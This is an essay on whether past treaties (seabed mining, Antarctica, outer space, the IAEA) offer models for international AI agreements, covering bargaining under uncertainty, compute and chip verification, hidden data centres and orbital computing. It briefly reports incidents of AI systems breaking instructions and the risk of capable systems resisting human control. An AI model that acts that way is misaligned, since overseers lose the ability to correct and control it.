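The Chamber ruled unanimously on 18 July. It found a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm to NORI's right to a fair procedure, but did not suspend the inquiry, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). It ordered the ISA to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI reasonable time to answer. It also ordered both sides to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse. The Chamber may not review how the ISA uses its discretion, but it held that it could review whether the procedure was fair. It has yet to decide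 the cases themselves.

The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as protection for its subsidiaries' rights, while Greenpeace Canada (2026) presented them as a refusal to stop the investigation. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because the ISA may continue its investigation but must run it more carefully.

NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July, and the Council extended it at the same session. The 1994 agreement requires an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control. The missing mining code is an obvious reason of that kind, but good faith is harder to judge. Greenpeace argued that data NORI and TOML had collected under their ISA contracts went into the American applications. France, Germany and others agreed to the extension on condition that it would not limit the inquiry. Brazil said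 the extension "constitutes no pronouncement whatsoever on contractors' compliance".

The Council gave the Commission until the end of its July 2027 session to provide the explanations the Chamber ordered, so the inquiry may well outlast NOAA's decision. Even a finding against NORI would have limited effect, because the ISA can suspend or end a contract for serious violations, but TMC USA has no contract with the ISA.

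### A brake that works only on members

The ISA was supposed to organise mining and share the proceeds. The regime is failing by that measure, because so far there are no proceeds. If the consultants are right about the cost of compensation, there may be very little to share even once mining starts.

The seabed regime has done better at preventing damage, although it deserves only part of the credit. Until recently, low metal prices and difficult engineering kept companies away. Since 2021 the unfinished mining code has probably mattered more, because The Metals Company had a sponsor, a site and a trial machine but no settled rules to mine under. Delay is valuable if mining may permanently harm habitats, since the nodules will still be there in twenty years. However, contractors that slow their surveys because there is no code also slow the research that the delay was meant to allow.

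Delay has also made the American route more attractive. If the Council had met Nauru's deadline, The Metals Company might have applied to the ISA and accepted international inspectors and royalties. But the American government wanted the minerals for its own reasons and might have offered easier terms anyway. UNCLOS could enter into force without the United States, but the ISA cannot control mining without American cooperation, or at least without members willing to turn away ships and metal licensed by the United States. One veteran delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that commercial mining without agreed international rules would have been inconceivable some years ago but "can no longer be ruled out".

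## Are the stakes of AI still uncertain enough for an early deal?

The seabed negotiators fought over profits that nobody had yet made. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing how to share the benefits of AI while neither is sure who will lead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can.) The paper considers an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better ones. One country might come out of it with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. That country would then have little reason to share and its rival would have little to offer, so the two would have to make any deal beforehand.

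### A certain half or a chance at nearly everything

Suppose two powers each think they have an even chance of winning an AI race. In Forethought's example, each controls 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If they agree to share, each gets 5,000.

The race then gives each government 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from the deal. But Forethought assumes that governments value units logarithmically, so that growing from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as growing from 1,000 to 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so an even chance of each is worth 2 on average, which is the logarithm of 100. Each government would therefore be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the race, and happier with the 5,000 from the deal.

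The same steps work for any odds. A power that wins with probability *p* can expect a value of

4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*

and the guaranteed amount with that value is 10⁴ᵖ, which is the same as 10,000ᵖ. The power will accept half of the total as long as this amount is no more than 5,000. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so 4*p* cannot exceed 3.7, and *p* cannot exceed about 0.92. Since the other power has the same limit, an even split suits both only if each has a chance of between about 8 and 92 per cent.

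| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Left over to divide | Would the leader accept half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | No |

Above the limit, a deal is still possible only if it heavily favours the leader. A leader with a 99 per cent chance of winning would want at least 91 per cent of everything.

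Forethought also shows that waiting shrinks the expected gains from a deal, whatever the current odds. Suppose the leader's chance is 80 per cent today and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90. The amount left over to divide is 8,409 today and would become 9,353 at 70 per cent or 6,016 at 90, an average of 7,685. The proof assumes that both governments share an estimate and revise it rationally.

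The leader may still prefer to wait, because its bargaining position could improve. If the two sides always divided the surplus equally, the leader in this example would get 5,789 units today, but waiting would be worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,091. The weaker side would get 4,211 today, and waiting would be worth 3,759 to it. The weaker side could therefore offer the leader 6,100 to settle now and keep 3,900, which would leave both better off than waiting.

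### How much the assumptions matter

The result depends heavily on governments disliking risk. A government that valued every unit equally would have no reason to accept half instead of racing at even odds. How much the loser loses matters much less. If the loser kept its present 10 units instead of falling to 1, the race would be worth 316 units at even odds, and the limit for an even split would fall only from 0.92 to 0.90.

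A deal is possible even if governments are somewhat overconfident. If each government put its own chance of winning at 90 per cent, each would want at least 3,981 units, and an even split would still satisfy both. At 95 per cent, each would want at least 6,310, and no division would satisfy both. A government that expects nobody to gain a decisive advantage is harder to persuade, because it sees no need to insure against a rival gaining one.

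In the model, at even odds, every division from 1:99 to 99:1 is better for both sides than the race. This shows that acceptable deals exist, but not that governments would settle on one. Fearon's argument that lasting deals are harder to strike applies fully here.

The proposal would also divide resources rather than limit dangerous AI. In that respect it is closer to Part XI of UNCLOS than to the Antarctic or space treaties, which mostly prohibit certain activities. The model leaves out the possibility that a race ends badly for both powers. Including that possibility would make the race less attractive and give both powers a reason to slow down as well as to share.

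### A promise the winner could break

Forethought considers these deals between great powers the most promising kind of early deal, but also the least tractable. No court or police force can make the United States and China keep an agreement. If one of them became confident that it could take nearly everything by breaking the agreement, sanctions and damage to its reputation would not deter it. The low-benefit country in Na and Shin's model also gains by leaving once it learns the facts, but leaving does not give it the power to ignore everyone else.

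One remedy would be for both powers to grow in step, with each retaliating against the other's small violations before they become large ones. This would work only if each could see the other's capabilities, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future. Forethought worries that a country could build up the key technologies in secret.

As another remedy, each side could give AI systems the authority to punish violations, including those by its own government, or the two sides could jointly build an enforcement body run by AI systems. But each would then have to check that the other's systems did what it claimed. Forethought admits that such mechanisms might seem "too strange, unfamiliar, or untested" to the people in charge. It is "fairly unsure" whether a deal could hold, though more hopeful than not. It also fears that governments might make nearly irreversible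 choices before they understand what they are giving away.

These serious doubts limit what the calculation can support. It gives two governments a reason to sign, but is not enough by itself to give the eventual winner a reason to comply.

### What governments can already see

Some of the uncertainty has gone, because AI companies already have large revenues, whereas seabed nodules have yet to produce any. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) was approaching $70 billion. Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes (2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined figure at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August.

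AI companies can have high revenue and still lose money. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the latest quarter. These losses make the company more dependent on future growth, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. A treaty that limited the training or use of AI could leave Anthropic paying for data centres it was not allowed to use fully. Two of the conditions for early agreement, low present value and no entrenched private users, are therefore clearly not met.

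It is harder to say who will win. American companies have the best models, but their lead is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best Chinese model with published weights was 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. A Mozilla report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the gap at four months, while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes about seven. These estimates use different measures, and comparisons of public models leave out any models that companies have not released.

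China is further behind in compute. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks it is "probably many years behind" on chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an interest in presenting American export controls as a success, but there is other evidence that China is short of compute. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July because it had run out of computing capacity.

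In an intelligence explosion, a lead of three to seven months might be decisive, or a late breakthrough might erase it. Nobody can turn these figures into a reliable probability, but they do not obviously put the American chance above 92 per cent. On Forethought's assumptions, there may still be enough uncertainty for an even split.

American policy nevertheless favours racing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports President Trump's view that the main thing in AI is to beat China. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) says Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

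The other conditions are mixed. Few states would need to agree, since a deal between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. The United States could offer something in return for restraint, such as access to its chips. But in November it tightened its restrictions on them, and Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy. If China succeeds in making its own, this offer will lose its value.

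### The argument that prevention was never likely

*The Early Death of International AI Governance*, a March 2025 essay by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that political incentives make it nearly impossible to create meaningful international rules before advanced AI arrives. Any treaty on leading models needs American support, Leicht writes, but the United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help and wants little from other countries on AI. A Chinese proposal would arouse American suspicion. Smaller powers have no leverage, and either great power may see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

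Leicht's second argument is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. In early 2025 the United States published rules that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. India was placed in the second tier, and European Union members were split between the first and second. Governments did not bargain furiously over their places, and Leicht argues that they would have if they had understood how important these chips were.

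The third argument is that negotiations take years, and in the meantime governments change their minds about what AI is for. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject. When AI became politically important, national leaders reopened compromises that their officials had already made, and the law almost failed. The same could happen to a treaty each time another government recognized AI's military or economic value.

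Leicht therefore expects governments to react to particular crises with narrow agreements. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the great powers limited their battleships only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht wants experts to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt at an emergency summit. More recently, Chatham House, a British research institute, has taken a similar view, calling binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" and suggesting that progress may have to wait until the harm from inaction is too great to ignore.

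One reply is that waiting for a crisis is itself dangerous. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that leaders who do nothing now may have to act under intense time pressure without the institutions or trust they need. Leicht accepts much of this and cites the Treaty of Versailles as an example of what goes wrong when angry politicians ignore their experts. But drafting agreements in advance does not provide inspectors or working relationships, which take longer to develop than an agreement takes to write.

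Another reply is that rivals agreed on nuclear law at the height of the Cold War, a point made in *defeatism on ai regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This is true, but it supports Leicht as much as his critics, because the IAEA followed Hiroshima and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis. The Antarctic Treaty is a better counterexample, because the superpowers demilitarised a continent before either had put weapons there. Even so, they gave up almost nothing in that agreement, whereas limits on AI would affect some of the most valuable companies in the United States.

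Events have weakened Leicht's second argument. In May, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, acknowledged that earlier talks between the United States and China had failed but thought the next ones could go differently. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and in November their leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Both governments now plainly think the technology matters. But neither agreement limits what companies may build, and a government that has learned how valuable AI is also knows better what it would give up by accepting a limit.

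The four earlier regimes suggest that Leicht is too pessimistic about preventive agreements in general but probably right about broad limits on AI today. Governments do make rules in advance when they give up little by doing so. They would more easily agree to ban a specific use that neither power wants, such as letting AI decide alone to launch a nuclear weapon, than to cap the size of models.

### Which harms are still ahead

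Some harm from AI has already happened. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Bessent says attackers are using Chinese models in cyberattacks. According to Mills, leading companies were also investigating tens of thousands of incidents by September 2026 in which their technology itself took steps that reasonable researchers would call problematic. That category is broad, and the number does not show how many of the incidents hurt anyone.

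A treaty against AI-assisted hacking would therefore come after the harm. The harms of greatest concern in Lawfare have not yet occurred: mass unemployment, new weapons of mass destruction invented with AI's help, and the loss of human control over autonomous machines. No country has gained a decisive strategic advantage from AI either. An agreement on any of these would still be anticipatory, much as the IAEA's Statute was even though it came after Hiroshima.

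However, the incidents of 2026 are a weaker warning than Hiroshima. In 1956 everyone knew what a bomb in another country's hands could do, because they had seen what the first ones did. An AI agent that breaks its instructions on an office task does not show what would happen if a much more capable system resisted control. Governments may disagree about whether such an incident is an early sign of disaster or a fault that engineers will soon fix.

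The veil of uncertainty also applies little to some of these dangers. If humans lost control of a powerful system, everyone might suffer, so the main uncertainty is how likely and how severe the loss would be. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, early talks have no advantage under that kind of uncertainty. The case for acting early is instead that governments may learn how large the danger was only from a disaster they cannot reverse, a situation the model does not cover.

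### Treaty time and AI time

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview recorded in July. Forecasters usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. Such forecasts are uncertain, but earlier negotiations give an idea of what they would mean for a treaty. The last column of the table assumes that AI talks begin in January 2027 and move at the same pace as those negotiations.

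| Agreement | Starting point | Years to signature | Years to entry into force | An AI treaty at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | American invitation, May 1958 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2030 |
| IAEA Statute | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2030 |
| Outer Space Treaty | Eisenhower's proposal, September 1960 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 2034 |
| Madrid Protocol (Antarctic mining ban) | Hawke's announcement, May 1989 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2035 |
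| UNCLOS, Part XI | Pardo's speech, November 1967 | 15.1 | 27.0 | 2054 |

How long a treaty seems to take depends heavily on the starting point. The Antarctic Treaty took thirteen years to enter into force, counting from the first American scheme of 1948, while the final talks on the space treaty took only seven months. Governments can move quickly when they have already agreed on the substance.

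A treaty as quick as the Antarctic one would arrive in time if "a few years" means four or five, but none of these timetables would be fast enough if it means one or two. An agreement between two governments could avoid the long wait for dozens of ratifications, although an American treaty would still need the Senate's approval. The facts would also keep changing during negotiations. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to nearly $70 billion thirteen months later, less time than even the Antarctic negotiations took.

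Governments would have to predict less to sign a temporary agreement. Finke proposes a limit on the compute used to train a model, initially for five years, with a right to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. By Fearon's reasoning, a short deal should also be easier to reach. But Forethought points out that both powers might race for a stronger bargaining position as the deal neared its end, and it could collapse before it expired. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty's thirty-year review as an example of putting off a hard question, but that treaty has no end date, while a five-year compute limit would lapse unless its members renewed it.

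## Why rules for places may not fit a general-purpose technology

An AI treaty would have to define what it applied to. The Antarctic Treaty covers everything south of a line on the map, but AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy and the armed forces, and it already runs inside every country that might sign. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports that critics often reject the comparison for this reason. The objection is stronger against comparisons with Antarctica and outer space, because nuclear energy, like AI, at least operates on national territory.

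### Where the old clauses stop working

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. The clause is simple to apply because it covers anybody who builds a base there. A similar clause for AI could not be tied to a place, because the same language model in the same data centre can translate a hospital leaflet and sort intercepted messages for an army on the same day. Negotiators would have to forbid armies to use ordinary commercial software, or write a list of forbidden uses and keep revising it. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation would not work either, because nearly every AI data centre already has an owner and stands in some country, whereas nobody owned the Moon in 1967.

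Röhrlich warns against assuming that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where that line was, and governments settled its position by negotiation. Uranium enriched to 19 per cent behaves much like uranium enriched to 21 per cent, but only the latter counts as highly enriched under safeguards. Governments could draw an equally arbitrary line for AI, but they would need to base it on something as measurable as enrichment.

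In the older regimes, entry is also hard to hide. Parties to the Antarctic Treaty must give advance notice of their expeditions, and even an unannounced expedition would need a ship. A trained model is a file that can fit on a portable drive. For example, a model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up about a terabyte. A rule requiring notice before a model crossed a border would therefore depend on the sender's honesty.

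Copying also defeats the kind of stock-taking that nuclear safeguards rely on. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. Copying does make sharing easier, though. A company that gives up a seabed site loses the nodules on it, but a developer could give a government a complete copy of its model and keep the original.

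Companies build the leading AI models, whereas states held most of the dangerous nuclear technology in the mid-1950s. This difference makes the Antarctic Treaty's clause giving observers complete freedom of access the hardest to apply to AI. The Antarctic stations of 1959 belonged to governments and contained little that was secret. A data centre may hold customers' private data and model weights worth billions of dollars, and an inspector with complete access might copy the weights onto a drive and take them. Governments could be made responsible for their AI developers, as the space treaty makes them responsible for satellite companies, but that would not let other governments inspect those developers.

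Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The treaty has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union broke it with a secret weapons programme that defectors later exposed.

Private ownership need not rule out inspection, however. IAEA inspectors regularly visit company-owned nuclear plants. In the early 1980s, governments and enrichment companies agreed on short-notice visits to centrifuge halls, which let inspectors check for highly enriched uranium without studying how the centrifuges worked. An AI treaty might similarly let inspectors see power readings and records but not model weights.

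The hardest difference to overcome is how much a government would give up by abstaining. Governments gave up little when they accepted bans with no expiry date in Article I of the Antarctic Treaty and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. A government that accepted a permanent ban on advanced AI would give up an unknown amount of economic growth, and its army might later face an opponent that had broken the ban.

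Governments would give up less under a treaty that left existing AI alone. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban large-scale training but let data centres keep running services such as ChatGPT. Businesses would keep the gains they have already made, though governments would still lose whatever benefits better models might bring.

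### Counting chips

Hardware offers a way around some of these difficulties. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, a large data centre and as much electricity as a town uses. People cannot copy this equipment as they can software. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour compute as an indirect measure of danger because regulators can check it before training starts. Tests of a finished model may miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation. A treaty on compute would follow the example of the IAEA, but with chips in place of uranium.

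In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a computing site would have to be to escape the checks in eight proposals of this kind. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could count every new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today, and that governments could halt production as a last resort.

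Tracking a chip after its sale is harder. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes smuggling on a scale that undermines American export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips. The options are inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

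In one design for such signals, a computer at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

The American chip industry's association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of the chip designer Nvidia told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The company already has a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).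 But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another computer respond in the chip's place.

Inspectors at a declared data centre could use cameras, power readings and measurements of network traffic. They could also repeat part of a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would rerun a randomly chosen stretch between two copies with the same data and check whether they got the second copy. A match would show that the declared training took place, but inspectors would also have to account for every chip's working hours to find out what the other chips in the building were doing.

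They would find it harder to tell forbidden training from inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Chips that train a model together normally exchange large amounts of data constantly, while inference needs much less. The draft treaty would therefore allow limits on the speed of connections between chips. This difference is becoming less useful because developers now also train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers, and the attempts are inference.

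### What could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden data centres are the weakest point in all these schemes. Their main example is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit) draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

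How much a hidden site matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The table assumes that each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of its maximum.

| H100s at one site | Power | Could satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, unless its owner hides it very well | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
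| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless its owner hides it | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | 4 weeks | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Four of the eight proposals set a ceiling on training compute. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and the draft treaty at 10²⁴. A site small enough to escape detection by satellite would need about eight years or more to reach 10²⁷, so governments could police that ceiling fairly well. But a thousand chips could reach 10²⁴ in a month. A low ceiling leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it is much harder to verify.

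Sales records would narrow the gap. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. If a treaty set its "significant quantity" at 10,000 chips, as the IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium, about a hundred significant quantities would be missing from the accounts on the first day. The more realistic danger is that somebody spreads the missing chips among many small sites, because a million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would be almost impossible to hide.

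Concealment makes detection less certain at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives underwater data centres as an example of sites inspectors would struggle to find. Satellites are also unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards and any legal or commercial obstacles. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is a more serious omission for a treaty.

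### Cheaper training, published weights and orbit

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so any fixed limit goes out of date. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take little more than 10²⁴ in two years, and a site with 1,000 chips could train it in about one month instead of ten. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to revise the limit regularly, using standard tests of ability to decide how far to move it. This would keep the limit relevant, but each reduction would bring it closer to what a hidden site can do. Developers are also learning to train models over slow connections, which would let them split one run among several small sites.

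Anyone who downloads a model's published weights avoids most of the cost of training and needs chips only to run or alter the model. The draft treaty would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, which 100 chips in a container could reach in a month. A treaty could stop companies from publishing future models, but nobody could recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Computing in orbit would put the chips out of inspectors' reach. The National Law Review notes that every major set of AI rules depends on somebody being able to audit the system. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) reports that several regulators privately admit no existing power of inspection or seizure applies in orbit. The space treaty still requires a government to supervise the operator, but Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, says the United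 States has no specific regulations for AI data centres in space.

American regulators have approved up to a million of SpaceX's data-centre satellites (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). On 1 December, Nvidia announced a computing platform for them (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

Orbital data centres probably won't affect a limit on training for some years. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that, unless AI transforms the economy first, orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030. Launch costs would have to fall from about $1,500 per kilogram to around $100 for orbital data centres to compete with those on the ground. Slow links between satellites would also probably limit orbital data centres to inference at first, so they would affect a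 treaty that regulated how people use AI sooner than one that limited training.

Computing in orbit is also easier to inspect in some ways. Other countries can see the rocket that launches each satellite, and the size of the satellite's solar panels limits its power and therefore its computing. A treaty could require inspectors to record the chips before launch. Other governments would then know roughly how much computing a satellite could do but not what it was computing, just as radar cannot show whether a satellite contains a bomb.

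### Which nuclear comparisons researchers accept

Most of the works in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the idea, and many researchers argue against copying any single existing institution. Common objections are that the IAEA has trouble with enforcement, that software is hard to monitor because it spreads and changes quickly, and that AI has had nothing like Hiroshima to unite governments. Researchers also tend not to call the whole competition in AI an arms race, because AI is not a particular weapon, though they see a risk of arms races in its military uses.

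They find other parts of nuclear history more useful. Several take the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will not see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Many also accept the case for controlling a physical input, which for AI would be chips instead of fissile material. Hatz notes that this comparison has limits, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of trained weights.

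Researchers disagree most about verification. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that governments could make verifying an AI treaty no harder than the nuclear verification problems they have already handled, if they concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods early. Others doubt that any AI treaty could match nuclear inspection.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite the differences, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't give negotiators a clause that would work. The review may make nuclear comparisons look more popular than they are, because it included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. People who dismiss the comparison in a few lines are probably underrepresented.

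### AI activities with clearer edges

Proposals for military AI in Hatz's review often focus on specific abilities that both sides would like to limit and could check. Outside military uses, advanced chipmaking probably comes closest to a bounded domain, because the factories are few, enormous and fixed in place. Permanent inspection also has a precedent in START I, a treaty on nuclear arsenals, which let American and Russian inspectors stay around the clock at some of each other's facilities and check every vehicle big enough to carry an item the treaty limited. But an AI chip fits in a pocket, so inspectors would have to count chips on the production line instead of watching the gate.

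The largest training runs also have a fairly clear boundary, because only a few companies can carry them out and the sites are hard to hide. But giving them up would be expensive, and the boundary will become less clear as training gets cheaper.

Computing in orbit takes place in an area that a treaty already covers, and, like Antarctica in 1959, it has little commercial value so far. A rule that operators must declare the chips on each satellite would be a small burden on them today. It may become harder to agree on once SpaceX has a large network to protect.

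A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would cover one narrow use of the technology rather than a place. Only nine countries would need to accept it, and they would give up little, but it would be very hard to verify. One study in Hatz's review concludes from a treaty on nuclear missiles that inspectors must be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Software that advises an officer may look the same as software that replaces one, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command system closely enough to tell the difference. Governments would have to rely mainly on each other's self-interest, much as they have with the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

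## What AI treaty proposals borrow, and what governments have agreed

People who want international rules for AI mostly cite the Outer Space Treaty, as evidence that rivals can agree on principles early, and the IAEA, as a model for inspection. They cite the Antarctic and seabed regimes less often, though their proposals contain some of the same ideas.

### The Outer Space Treaty as a model

In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020), then at DeepMind, calls the Outer Space Treaty "a highly successful example of geopolitical cooperation" on an uncertain technology. She was answering AI researchers who doubted that governments could agree even on general principles. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1967, when the world was at least as dangerous as it is now. Harding also argues that the treaty's "limited nature was a feature and not a flaw". Negotiators left out what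 they could not settle, so a framework was in place before anyone landed on the Moon.

The news site Quartz contrasted the Outer Space Treaty with the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The principles say that AI should benefit people and the planet, whereas the treaty forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. This comparison makes the treaty look slightly stronger than it is. Its Article I, on benefits for all countries, is as vague as the OECD principles, and its firmest bans apply to a place where neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had yet built anything.

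Harding concedes that the Outer Space Treaty cannot deal with debris, and that its drafters did not foresee private companies rich enough to explore space. Harding overstates the second point. Article VI makes governments responsible for private satellites because the United States and the Soviet Union had already argued about companies in space, though the drafters did not foresee a company with thousands of satellites.

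Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is more sceptical. Harding's later book, *AI Needs You* (2024), describes AI as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", which Chesterman considers an exaggeration. Chesterman also finds space an odd example for Harding to use in arguing that the public should have more say over technology, since private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk dominates the American programme.

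Chesterman's larger doubt is that companies, rather than governments, hold the technology. In 1967 two governments could promise restraint because they controlled the rockets. A government that made a similar promise about AI would first have to control its companies, and Chesterman thinks corporate lawyers have hopelessly outmatched the government lawyers who tried to apply existing laws to technology firms. The UN is also poorly suited to dealing with companies directly. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only "encourages the private sector" to obey the law.

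This is a strong objection to treating 1967 as a template, but agreement is still possible. The United States already restricts which chips its companies may sell to China. Private ownership mainly makes restraint harder for a government, because the firms that would lose money can lobby against it.

Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation argued in Quartz that any rules written now would probably be wrong or soon go out of date, and therefore wants a body that can adjust them. The space treaty has no such body, which is one reason many people look to the IAEA instead.

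### What "an IAEA for AI" means

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", an authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict how companies released them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The think tank CIRSD also lists the AI experts Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury as supporters, and names several nuclear policy specialists who argued against the comparison.

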